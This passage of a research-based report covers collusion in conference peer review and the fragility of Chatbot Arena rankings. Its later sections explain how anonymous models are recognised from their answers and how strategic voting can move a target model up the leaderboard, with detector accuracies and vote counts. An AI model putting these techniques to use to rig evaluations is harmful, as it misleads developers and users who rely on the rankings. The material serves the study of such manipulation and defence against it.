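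Rings that escaped detection could still get their members' papers assigned to allies for review. In the AAMAS data, when a ring of 16 placed 80% of its possible bids, 54% of its members had a paper reviewed by an ally. In the artificial data, up to 35% of the members of an undetected ring did.

### Rings within one specialty

Jecmen and colleagues planted rings of randomly chosen authors, who would often work on unrelated topics. Real colluders are more likely to share a specialty, which gives them an innocent reason to bid on one another's papers. Zhou and colleagues tested this case, which is harder to detect, in a simulated conference where 18 of the 140 reviewers colluded in eight small rings.

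A densest-subgraph search caught 16 of the 18 colluders but also flagged 73 innocent people. The researchers then ran TellTail on only the strongest bids, since colluders placed those on every target paper. It flagged about four people on average, about three of them colluders, and missed the other 15. These methods return a single group, so they are poorly suited to finding eight small rings at once. The results come from one simulated conference, so the exact numbers matter less than the trade-off between catching colluders and sparing honest specialists.

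Xing and Brian also found that no single kind of evidence worked well in their simulation. Counting bids did not expose simple pairs of colluders, because a bid on a partner's paper looked normal when both worked on similar topics. Searching for mutual bids worked somewhat better, but a ring could mostly defeat it by adding a third member. Colluders who placed extra bids as camouflage were slightly easier to catch with this search, because wider bidding creates more accidental matches. Xing and Brian therefore recommend combining evidence from bids, scores, assignments and authorship.

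### Why most accusations could be false

Even a much better detector could flag more honest reviewers than colluders if colluders are rare. Suppose that 50 of a conference's 10,000 reviewers collude, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest reviewers. It would flag 45 colluders and about 100 honest reviewers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 colluders | 45 | 5 |
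| 9,950 honest reviewers | about 100 | about 9,850 |

Only 45 of about 145 flagged reviewers, or 31%, are colluders. The general formula is

P(colluder, given a flag) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of reviewers who collude, s is the share of colluders that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest reviewers that it flags. For nine in ten accusations to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%, or five people.

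A second check with the same error rates would leave about 41 colluders and one honest reviewer flagged, if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In peer review the mistakes are probably related, because honest members of a small specialty could look suspicious in both their bids and their scores.

How many false alarms a conference can tolerate depends on what it does to the people it flags. If it only stops two flagged people from reviewing each other, an innocent pair loses only a suitable assignment. If it rejects their papers, a false alarm can damage a career, and under ICML's cascading penalties it could also harm innocent co-authors. Jecmen and colleagues want programme chairs to investigate by hand before taking any action.

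Organisers can also reduce the share of flagged reviewers who are honest by checking a smaller group in which collusion is more likely. For its 2027 conference, AAAI is auditing the reviews in mutual assignments that its software could not avoid, looking for "anomalous or unsupported scoring patterns". If all 50 colluders in the example were among 500 reviewers in such assignments, the same detector would flag 45 of them and only four or five honest reviewers.

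Many favours go only one way at a given conference, so a ban on mutual assignments does not prevent them. In Xing and Brian's simulation, such a ban removed only about a fifth of the assignments that simple pairs had obtained through collusion. In most of the other cases, one partner had received the other's paper but not vice versa. An audit of mutual assignments would miss those cases too.

### Removing a group's reviews

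Review scores offer evidence that colluders cannot hide by changing their bids. The method in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* deletes all the reviews written by a suspected group and recalculates which papers would get in. It then measures how much the group's own papers lose:

δ = (the group's accepted papers with its reviews − the number without them) / all accepted papers

Suppose a conference accepts 800 papers, including 12 by the group, and only eight of those 12 would get in without the group's reviews. The effect is 4/800, or 0.5%. The software repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flags the suspects if at most one of those groups has an effect as large as theirs. Two further measures are how much the group's reviews hurt outsiders' papers and how much reviewers disagree about the group's papers.

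The researchers planted collusion rings in the review scores from ICLR 2021, which had 2,594 submissions. When they gave the software the right group of suspects, the three measures together reliably detected most kinds of collusion once a ring had about 20 members. Many of these rings marked down outsiders as well as helping their friends, which gave the software more to detect. The measure of harm to outsiders could not detect rings that only promoted their own members' papers.

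When conference organisers have no list of suspects, as is usually the case, the software sorts reviewers into clusters by research interests and institution. It then adds or removes people one at a time to make the most suspicious clusters look even more suspicious. The researchers combined the results into a long list and a short list. For larger rings, the long list included about 80% of the colluders, but only about 55% of the people on it had colluded. More than 90% of the people on the short list were colluders, but it missed roughly four-fifths of the ring.

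Small rings were much harder to detect. The long list contained about 150 people even when the planted ring was small, so with a ring of ten, at least 140 would be innocent. The long list passed the researchers' strict statistical test every time only when the ring had about 30 or more members, and the short list only when it had about 120 or more. The pairs now recruiting each other online are far smaller.

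The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% in the tests, but it could be higher at real conferences. ICLR does not reveal who wrote each review, so the researchers matched reviews to people at random. This removed honest patterns, such as members of a small specialty sincerely rating one another's work highly. Programme chairs know who wrote each review, so they could check how often such groups are wrongly flagged.

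### Marking down rivals

A reviewer can also cheat alone by giving competing papers unfairly low scores. Searching the bids would not reveal this, because the reviewer does not try to be assigned a particular paper.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, used a laboratory experiment to study how competition affects peer review. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation article *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair* that the 144 participants played a simplified version of scientific publishing. They made pictures and reviewed one another's work to decide which would go on show. Stronger competition made the pictures more varied, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers.

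Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. Competition raised the rejection rate without improving the quality of the art selected. Balietti thought this was probably because strategic reviewers had also penalised good work.

The experiment shows that people will lower a rival's score when they benefit from it, but reviewers at a large conference have much less to gain. Pushing one rival below the acceptance threshold frees one place among thousands, and the reviewer's own paper benefits only if it is next in line. The temptation is greater at a small workshop, in a class graded on a curve, or when an area chair compares the two papers directly.

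### A statistical test for strategic rankings

Low scores alone are weak evidence, since some reviewers are strict. A careful cheat can also raise the scores of weak papers while lowering those of strong ones, which keeps the average normal. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) therefore presents a test for settings in which reviewers rank the work they receive instead of scoring it. Every reviewer must then put something first and something last, so being strict or generous doesn't affect the rankings.

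The test uses the fact that an honest ranking does not depend on the reviewer's own paper. For each reviewer, the software compares the final position of the reviewer's own work with the average position it would have had if the reviewer had ranked the others at random. It adds up the differences:

τ = Σ (actual position of own work − average position after a random ranking)

First place is position 1, so a negative τ means that reviewers' rankings tended to help their own work. The software then repeatedly shuffles the record of who wrote what, leaving every ranking unchanged, and recalculates τ each time. If all reviewers are honest, the real record should give a τ similar to those from the shuffled records. The test reports manipulation if the real τ is among the lowest 5%, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

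To see how people would cheat, the researchers had 55 students in a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University play a 20-player game. Each player had a value from 1 to 20, knew the values of four others, and had to rank those four. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. In the first four rounds, the students played against honest computer players, and in the fifth against one another.

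In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which brought no benefit on average. By the fourth round, 96% had learned to put their closest competitors last. For example, a player with a value of 10 who saw players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them, from first to last, 2, 16, 7, 12. The player with 12 comes last as the closest rival, and the player with 2 comes first because they are too weak to be a threat.

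Stelmakh and colleagues ran the test with and without impartial rankings like those a teacher or outside expert could provide. The table shows how often the test detected the manipulation.

| Round | With impartial rankings | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The impartial rankings made a large difference because the students had chosen strategies that work against honest players. Without these rankings, the software evaluated each strategy against other people's manipulated rankings, where it often failed to help, and the test detects only manipulation that succeeds. The researchers attributed the poor result in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of players. When they simulated 1,000 new assignments, the version with impartial rankings detected manipulation clearly more often than chance in every round.

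The test covers the whole group and doesn't identify individual cheats. This avoids false accusations against individuals, but organisers can't use the result to punish anyone. The test would also need changes before a large AI conference could use it. Such conferences collect scores instead of full rankings, and they assign papers by expertise, while the basic test assumes random assignment. Impartial rankings would require extra reviewers with no papers in the competition, and conferences lack such reviewers.

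### Partitioning and impartial rules

Organisers can instead remove the reason to mark down rivals. A rule is impartial if people cannot change their own result by changing how they judge others. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes partitioning, which splits people into separate groups, as a popular way to make a rule impartial.

Suppose a conference divides its authors, along with their papers, into a red group and a blue group, and has each author review only papers from the other group. The conference ranks each group's papers separately and accepts a fixed number from each. A red author's scores can change only the order of the blue papers. Lying can't help the author's own paper, because it competes only with other red papers.

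The conference has to fix the number of places for each group in advance, or at least prevent reviewers from influencing it to their own advantage. If it combined all papers into one list, red authors could help their own papers by giving every blue paper a low score.

Accepting a fixed number of papers from each group means that some good papers are rejected when one group happens to be stronger. If ten papers compete for four places and are split randomly into two equal groups, there is a 52% chance that the four best papers will not divide evenly and at least one will be rejected. The share of good papers affected is smaller at larger conferences. With 1,000 papers and 250 places, a random split would displace only five or six of the best 250 on average, even if every score were accurate.

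For a specialised conference, losing suitable reviewers may matter more. If the best expert on a red paper is also red, they can't review it. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (2022) examines this loss in terms of evaluators' expertise. Stelmakh and colleagues add that impartial rules use judgments less efficiently, create more work for organisers and can reduce reviewers' effort. They developed their test partly to help organisers decide whether manipulation is serious enough to justify these drawbacks.

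Co-authorship makes the groups harder to form. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) points out that a conference paper can have several authors who also review, and that each of them may have other papers. If Ann has a paper with Ben, and Ben has another with Carla, all three must be in the same group. Otherwise, one of them could affect the ranking of their own paper. Long chains of co-authors can force a large part of a research field into one group, leaving organisers few ways to split it.

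More sophisticated rules can reduce these losses but not remove them. Suppose Ann and Ben may each nominate the other for a prize or abstain, and the rule must choose one winner. If both nominate, one of them, say Ann, has at most a 50% chance of winning. Now suppose Ann abstains while Ben still nominates her. Under an impartial rule, her own decision can't change her chance of winning, so she still wins at most half the time, even though she is the only person nominated.

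The limit is less severe when everyone has to nominate somebody. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) proves that even then, no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with, on average, more than three-quarters as many nominations as the most popular candidate.

Impartiality does not stop people from trading favours. If reviewers are split into two groups that review each other's papers, two colluders in different groups can give each other's papers high scores. Neither changes their own result directly, but each benefits from the other's review. A random split would prevent about half of all colluding pairs from reviewing each other by putting both members in the same group. A ring of three or more would often have members in both groups, who could still review each other.

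## How few votes can decide the top of a leaderboard

A single reviewer can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. One vote on a leaderboard has far less influence over a model's score, but it may still change the model's rank, even when nobody is trying to cheat, because neighbouring models are often only a few points apart.

### The influence of a single vote

Suppose two models have fought 10,000 battles against each other and won 5,000 each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their strengths is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their wins, which is zero here. If one of them then gets 100 extra wins, the gap becomes

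ln(5,100 / 5,000) = 0.0198

Multiplying by 174 converts this to about 3.4 Elo points, so each extra vote is worth roughly 0.03 points.

A shift of 3.4 points could have decided several places on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November 2026, when the third and fourth models both had 1,512 points and the eighth and ninth both had 1,502. The same shift would not change the rank of a model whose nearest rival is 20 points away.

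A vote has more influence on a model with fewer battles. If the opponents are about as strong as the model, one extra win or loss changes its estimated strength by roughly 2/n, where n is its number of battles. Surprising results also have more influence, because the change is proportional to the difference between the predicted and actual results. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and loses, its estimated strength falls almost twice as far as it would after a loss to an equal opponent.

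### Removing the most influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a tiny share of the votes could change which models are in the top k, where k might be 1, 5 or 20. They looked for the votes whose removal would change the order most. A ranking is robust at the 1% level, for example, if the top k stays the same whichever votes are removed, up to 1% of the total.

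There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from a record of 57,000, according to *Study*, a 2026 MIT News article about the research. Trying them all would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find promising sets of votes.

Their software first fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. It picks one AI model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest pair. For each vote, it then calculates how quickly the gap between the two would change if that vote counted slightly less. This rate is the vote's influence score, and adding up the scores gives a quick prediction:

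gap after removal ≈ original gap − Σ influence of the removed votes

The software deletes the votes that do most to keep the higher-ranked model ahead, then recalculates the whole ranking exactly. It reports a change only if the order reverses in the new ranking. With about 50,000 votes, the check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

The table shows how many removals were enough to change first place. Vision Arena is a sister leaderboard for questions about images, Webdev Arena is one for web development, and Search Arena is one for answers based on web searches. MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions.

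| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

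Lower places on Chatbot Arena could be just as easy to change. Removing three votes swapped the fifth- and sixth-ranked models, and removing one vote swapped the tenth and eleventh.

In both of the votes that decided first place, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. Without those votes, it took first place from another version of GPT-4. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for programming projects to put on a student's CV. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4-0125-preview's as clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters might have misclicked or not paid attention, but that nobody can know.

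The method was likely to pick out odd-looking votes, because surprising results have the most influence on the ranking. Removing a different pair of upsets might also have changed the leader, so these two voters had no special power over it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its carefully written questions and its expert judges, who were mostly graduate students. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly robust with a language model as the judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so there are fewer models with similar scores.

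A ranking can be fragile even without careless voting. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team, and those results don't depend on anyone's opinion. Close competition is probably a large part of the cause. When the researchers took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. Taking out the second to fifth models raised this to 63, still only 0.1% of the votes.

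### Removing votes is different from adding them

Outsiders cannot delete other people's votes from Arena, so the result does not mean that two dishonest voters could have changed the leader. The test also uses the full voting record to select which votes to delete. A manipulator has to add votes in whatever battles the site offers, and needs more of them as the number of recorded votes grows.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared the effects of removing, reversing and adding votes on seven of the same datasets. They changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data by removing five votes, by reversing three, or by adding nine. On Vision Arena, Webdev Arena and MT-bench, they found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5% more votes.

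That last result probably reflects the limits of the search. For Vision Arena, 5% is almost 1,500 votes, and that many extra losses should displace a leader that can be displaced by removing 28 votes. The two teams also reported different counts for removals. On Webdev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove 179 votes, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only 18. Both teams recalculated the rankings after removing the votes, so each number was enough in that team's setup, but neither is necessarily the minimum.

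Huang and colleagues' method can miss fragile rankings because of masking, in which several votes can have a large effect when removed together even though none looks important alone. A small set of votes that changes the order may therefore exist even if the software doesn't find one.

The test also can't detect a bias that many honest voters share, such as a preference for longer answers, because it removes only a few votes.

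Losing votes at random is much less disruptive. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 attempts. On all the other datasets, the leader never changed.

### Careless voters and honest disagreement

Some people may vote at random because they came to use the models for free and don't care about the ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested the effect on the same set of Chatbot Arena votes from the public. They treated the recorded votes as correct, replaced some with random ones, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

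| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%, so chance probably explains much of the movement.

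Random voting does not favour any particular model, but it does make the models look more alike. If a share r of the votes is random, a model that would otherwise win with probability p wins with probability

(1 − r)p + r/2

If 10% of votes are random, a 58% win rate falls to 57.2%, and a lead of 56 Elo points shrinks to about 50. The stronger model still comes out ahead on average. The three models in the experiment together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so their ranks were based on relatively few votes and were less stable. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

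Careless votes are hard to identify because sincere voters often disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to assess answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged five aspects separately, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed little even when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o.

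One unusual vote is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues think careless users may be easier to detect from all their votes, since people tend to agree more about which models are better overall than about individual answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began filtering out users with statistically anomalous, arbitrary voting patterns. A filter based on a user's overall pattern would not catch a single misclick by someone who usually votes carefully.

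Both research teams suggest collecting more than a simple preference. Arena could ask voters how confident they are or why they chose an answer. This would give Arena more information, but the extra effort might put people off voting.

### Confidence intervals as a warning

Arena warns readers about small leads by publishing margins of error and rank spreads. In mid-November 2026, for example, its top two models were four points apart but had the same rank spread, so neither was clearly better. A lead that disappears when two votes are removed is also far too small to be statistically convincing. The published margins and spreads are therefore a good answer to the most striking result in Huang and colleagues' study, at least for readers who look beyond the raw rank.

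Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, in which several models could share first place. They counted a change whenever a model joined or left that group. Causing a change required removing 29 votes on Chatbot Arena with public voters, 125 on Vision Arena and 160 on Webdev Arena. On expert-judged MT-bench it took 92, the same as before.

Intervals therefore made most of the rankings harder to change, but several still changed after far less than 1% of the votes were removed. Many of these changes were much less serious than the leader losing its place. On Chatbot Arena and Vision Arena, another model joined the group in first place, which can happen as soon as two intervals that were barely apart begin to overlap.

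Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a lower-ranked model had to rise until its entire interval was above that of the model it overtook. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of the scores. But a few removals were sometimes enough, such as 19 for the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data.

A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if Arena collected a new random sample of votes, while the vote-removal test checks whether the result depends on a small part of the votes already collected. The usual interval calculation assumes that votes are independent, so the interval can be too narrow if one person votes many times and asks similar questions.

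A leader's advantage can be statistically convincing even when removing a small share of the votes would reverse the ranking. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. Suppose two models fight a million battles without ties, and one wins 501,000. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 20, but removing 2,001 of the winner's victories, or 0.2% of the votes, would reverse the order. With 10,000 battles, an equally convincing lead would be 5,100 wins to 4,900, and reversing it would require removing 201 victories, or 2% of the votes. Equally convincing leads are therefore more likely to fail the 1% rule on leaderboards with more votes.

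The model with the highest score also tends to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks and lowered the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points to correct for it. These benchmarks are fixed tests that don't use votes, but a leaderboard that ranks models by noisy vote-based scores has the same problem. Developers can exploit it by entering several clones of a model and waiting for one to get a lucky score.

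### Arena's volume in 2026

The results showing that Arena's rankings are fragile come from old samples of votes. The main Chatbot Arena sample covers 64 models, with an average of 1,800 battles per model. The November 2026 leaderboard had 427 models and about 160 times as many votes, for an average of roughly 43,000 battles per model.

A new leader can have far fewer votes. In mid-November, the first-placed model had only 4,273 votes, while the second had 20,779. Changing one of the leader's wins to a loss would have lowered its strength by about 4/n, where n is its number of votes, or 0.16 Elo points (174 × 4/4,273). About 25 such changes would have erased its four-point lead. This rough estimate treats the opponents as equally strong and ignores ties and style control.

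A new leader's score usually becomes more certain as votes accumulate. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles it inserts into some ordinary chats, which increases the daily total. These votes favoured the answer on the left, so Arena had to correct for that bias. Arena releases only some of its votes, so nobody else can run the removal test on the full current record.

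## Recognising anonymous models and voting strategically

Arena picks the models and hides their names, so a strategic voter must first recognise which model wrote an answer and then choose the vote that most helps the target model. Researchers have found the first step fairly easy. Most of the manipulator's effort goes into getting through enough battles.

### Recognising a model from its answers

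The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Many models name their family or developer, though usually not the exact version. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) asked models on the live site while recording which ones Arena was showing. They traced 64 unreleased models to 10 developers and could not identify the developers of another 14. The method is little use for changing the ranking, because Arena discards votes from battles where an answer reveals the model's identity. Singh and colleagues relied on that rule to keep their own activity from affecting the scores.

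A manipulator therefore has to recognise a model from ordinary answers, and simple statistics are often enough. Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Huang and colleagues who studied vote removal, tested this on 22 models from Arena in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected 50 answers from each model to every prompt and trained a separate classifier for each combination of prompt and target model.

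The classifier used only word counts. It applied logistic regression, which gives each word a weight for how strongly it points to the target, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. On English prompts, it was right 92–96% of the time for the seven models with detailed results. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half of the answers came from the target. Answer length alone gave 63–78% accuracy. On the types of prompt that worked best, word counts gave more than 95% accuracy. Collecting the answers for 200 prompts cost at most $440.

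Two features of this test made it easier than recognising a model on Arena. Each classifier handled only the prompt it was trained on, so a manipulator would have to keep reusing a limited set of prompts. The target model had also written half of the test answers, whereas on a leaderboard with 129 models, a given model appears in only about one battle in 65 if the site picks pairs at random.

When the target is that rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms, as in the search for colluding reviewers. In 45,000 battles, the target would appear about 700 times. A detector with a 5% error rate would catch about 660 of them but also raise more than 2,000 false alarms. The votes cast on those false alarms would be spread over many other models and probably do the target little harm, unless the detector often misidentified one close rival as the target.

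Min and colleagues tried the harder task of identifying which of 25 models had written an answer. They trained a small language model on answers to thousands of prompts and tested it on new ones. Its first guess was right 77–80% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing, and the correct model was among its first five guesses at least 96% of the time. It also identified the correct model for 328 of 360 answers that three models gave on Arena itself, in the mode that shows the models' names.

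Promoting one's own model is much easier than singling out a competitor's, because developers can run their own model on an anonymous answer and calculate how likely it would have been to produce those words. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this method on three openly available models. It caught 91–100% of the target model's answers and wrongly attributed 10–13% of other models' answers to it. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues add that a developer could build in a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text that only the developer knows how to find.

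In the most recent tests, models whose inner workings are secret were harder to recognise. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested ten models on prompts written by Arena users and used software to flag the answers most likely to come from the target model. For six of the seven models with public weights, more than 80% of the flagged answers came from the target, and for the seventh the figure was slightly below 80%. For three OpenAI models, the researchers could only compare the wording with a fresh answer from the same model, and about 40–50% of the flags were right. Flagging answers at random would have been right 25% of the time.

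Those figures would also be lower on a real leaderboard. If the target wrote one answer in 55 instead of one in four, the same software's figure would drop from 80% to about 18%. Fleisig and colleagues consider their methods good enough for strategic voting, but their main simulations assume that the manipulator already knows which models are in each battle.

Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a more elaborate detector using close imitations of the target. When they gave it two answers, one always from the target, it picked the target's answer 89–100% of the time for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Using word counts gave 63–89% accuracy on the same task. Hiding the prompt from the detector changed its accuracy by less than four percentage points, so it probably relied on the model's style rather than on how well the answer fitted the question. In most real battles neither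 answer comes from the target, and a detector would have to recognise that too.

Images are at least as easy to trace as text. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 22 image generators on 280 prompts from a public leaderboard. For each prompt, they made 30 images with every generator, converted each image into a list of numbers that captures its content and style, and averaged each generator's lists. They then attributed each anonymous image to the generator with the nearest average, and were right 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% for random guessing.

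This method works even when users can't choose the prompt, as on many image leaderboards. It requires a lot of preparation. The main test used 660 reference images per prompt, although the researchers also report high accuracy with fewer.

### Waiting for the target model

The most obvious strategy is to vote for the target model whenever it appears and abstain from every other battle. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues simulated this by adding votes to about 1.67 million real ones. They assumed a 95% accurate detector and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

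| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

In the fifth row, the manipulator attacked the leader by voting against it each time it appeared. The last-place model took few votes to move because it had only 2,443 on record, while the fifth-place model had 47,703.

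The table shows about 65 battles for every vote, and one model out of 129 should appear about once in every 65 battles. The published vote counts therefore seem to include only battles in which the target was present, and not the votes a manipulator would cast after false alarms. The number of battles is the better measure of the work involved. At one minute per battle, 206,000 battles would take more than 3,400 hours, so a manipulator would need software or many helpers.

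An attacker with a less accurate detector needs only moderately more votes and battles. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues also simulated moving the last-placed model up 50 places. This took 1,246 votes and 80,000 battles with a perfect detector, and 1,383 votes and 100,000 battles with a 90% accurate one.

Cho and Kim found something similar when they compared seven detection methods in a simulation based on about 140,000 Arena battles from 2025. Moving a model from fifth to first took between 21,800 and 26,400 battles, and their own detector did no better than word statistics. The choice of detector mattered more for a model that started in 45th place, which took 64,700 battles to reach first with their detector and 109,100 with one that measured only answer length.

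How often the target model appears can matter more than the detector, and Arena gives new models extra battles. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 battles on the live site and found that 20% of the answers came from two models released two days later. Each appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, 696 appearances would take about 3,500 battles instead of 45,000. These figures are rough because the sample is small. A developer knows its own release dates, so it could time its votes for when its model gets extra battles.

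A few strategic votes can also have no visible effect. Zhao and colleagues simulated strategic voting for three models on a much smaller record of about 57,000 votes. When the manipulator controlled 10% of the votes, all three rose by at least four places. With 1%, two rose by two or three places and the third fell by two.

### Why votes on other models help

A manipulator can use fewer battles by also voting against the target's rivals. Cho and Kim simulated a manipulator who voted for the target when it appeared and otherwise voted against any of the top three models in the initial ranking.

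| Goal for a model in fifth place | Only voting for the target | Also voting against the top three |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 45,800 battles, 1,618 votes | 22,200 battles, 3,066 votes |
| Second place | 16,800 battles, 564 votes | 2,000 battles, 243 votes |

Reaching first place took half as many battles but almost twice as many votes, because the manipulator now had a reason to vote in a larger share of battles. Reaching second place took fewer battles and fewer votes.

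A vote between two other models can still help the target, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together. If model C beats model B, C's estimated strength rises and B's falls. A target that has often beaten C may also gain, since its earlier wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent.

The effect is easiest to see in the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose ten voters rank three candidates:

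- Five voters rank B first, A second and C third.
- Four voters rank A first, B second and C third.
- One voter ranks C first, B second and A third.

B wins with 15 points, ahead of A with 13 and C with 2. If the four voters who prefer A move C up to second place, although they think B is better, each of their ballots moves one point from B to C.

| Candidate | Honest ballots | After A's supporters promote C |
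|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 |
| B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 6 |

A now wins without gaining any points, although six of the ten voters still prefer B to A.

The same ballots can be read as leaderboard votes. A voter who ranks three candidates has in effect judged three battles, A against B, A against C and B against C, and each Borda point is one win. The four supporters of A changed their votes only in the battle between B and C. Every pair met ten times, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the candidates by total wins and produces the same change of leader.

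Bradley–Terry rankings on Arena don't exactly match the Borda count, because some pairs of models meet far more often than others. Fleisig and colleagues nevertheless expected Bradley–Terry leaderboards to share the Borda count's known weaknesses, and they designed their attacks around them. They cite research documenting strategic voting that exploited these weaknesses in Kiribati, a Pacific island country that uses the Borda count for some elections.

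### Using every battle

Min and colleagues designed a strategy that uses almost every battle. Their software identifies both models and calculates how each possible vote would change the gap between the target and the model ranked one place above it. It then selects the vote that helps the target most, which may be a tie or an abstention. A second version needs only the published scores and estimates the effect with the online Elo formula that the site once used.

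They simulated these strategies on top of a record of about 1.7 million votes. The table shows the average number of places gained by six target models, whose average starting rank was 92nd out of 129. These results are for a manipulator who always identifies the models correctly.

| Battles | Voting only when the target appears | Using every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
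| 50,000 | 13 | 21–22 |

The middle column is for a manipulator who abstains whenever the target is absent. Min and colleagues also tried versions that declared a tie, voted at random or voted like a typical user in those battles. Across all four versions, the target gained an average of about four places from 20,000 battles.

The strategies that used every battle still raised the target five or six places when it never appeared in the manipulator's battles. This is the clearest evidence that votes on other models affect the target's rank.

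The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure of only "hundreds" of new votes to improve rankings. The detailed results do not support this as typical. The smallest attack listed used 5,000 votes for an average gain of five places, or about 1,000 votes per place, though a model whose ranking is easy to shift might gain one place with a few hundred.

Part of the confusion comes from what counts as a vote. Min and colleagues count every battle, including those in which the manipulator abstains. In 20,000 battles, a given model out of 129 would appear about 310 times. A manipulator who voted only in those battles would gain five places with about 310 votes, while one who used every battle would gain ten places with up to 20,000. Waiting for the target therefore gains far more places per vote but fewer per battle.

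When the manipulator could not identify the models in half of the battles, the average gain from using every battle fell from ten places to between four and six. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the manipulator's gain by no more than two places.

Min and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and their own imperfect classifier. The better of their two strategies raised four target models by about five places on average. Voting only for the target gained about two places, even with perfect identification.

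Models near the top were harder to move. Min and colleagues tested 22 other models, most of which started higher in the ranking. Voting in every battle raised them by an average of two places, compared with one place when voting only in battles that included the target model. The model that started fifth rose to fourth, and the one that started fourth didn't move. A gain of ten places is therefore realistic for a model in the lower half of such a ranking, but not for one competing for the lead.

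### The November 2026 results

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the approach on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, and let the manipulator add up to 10,000 more. In their first strategy, which resembled that of Min and colleagues, the software calculated for each battle which winner would help the target most.

The largest gain was 20 places, by a model that rose from 41st to 21st. Of the 55 models, 23 gained more than ten places and eight moved into the top five. Moving up two or three places took far fewer votes, under 2,000 for a fairly large group of models.

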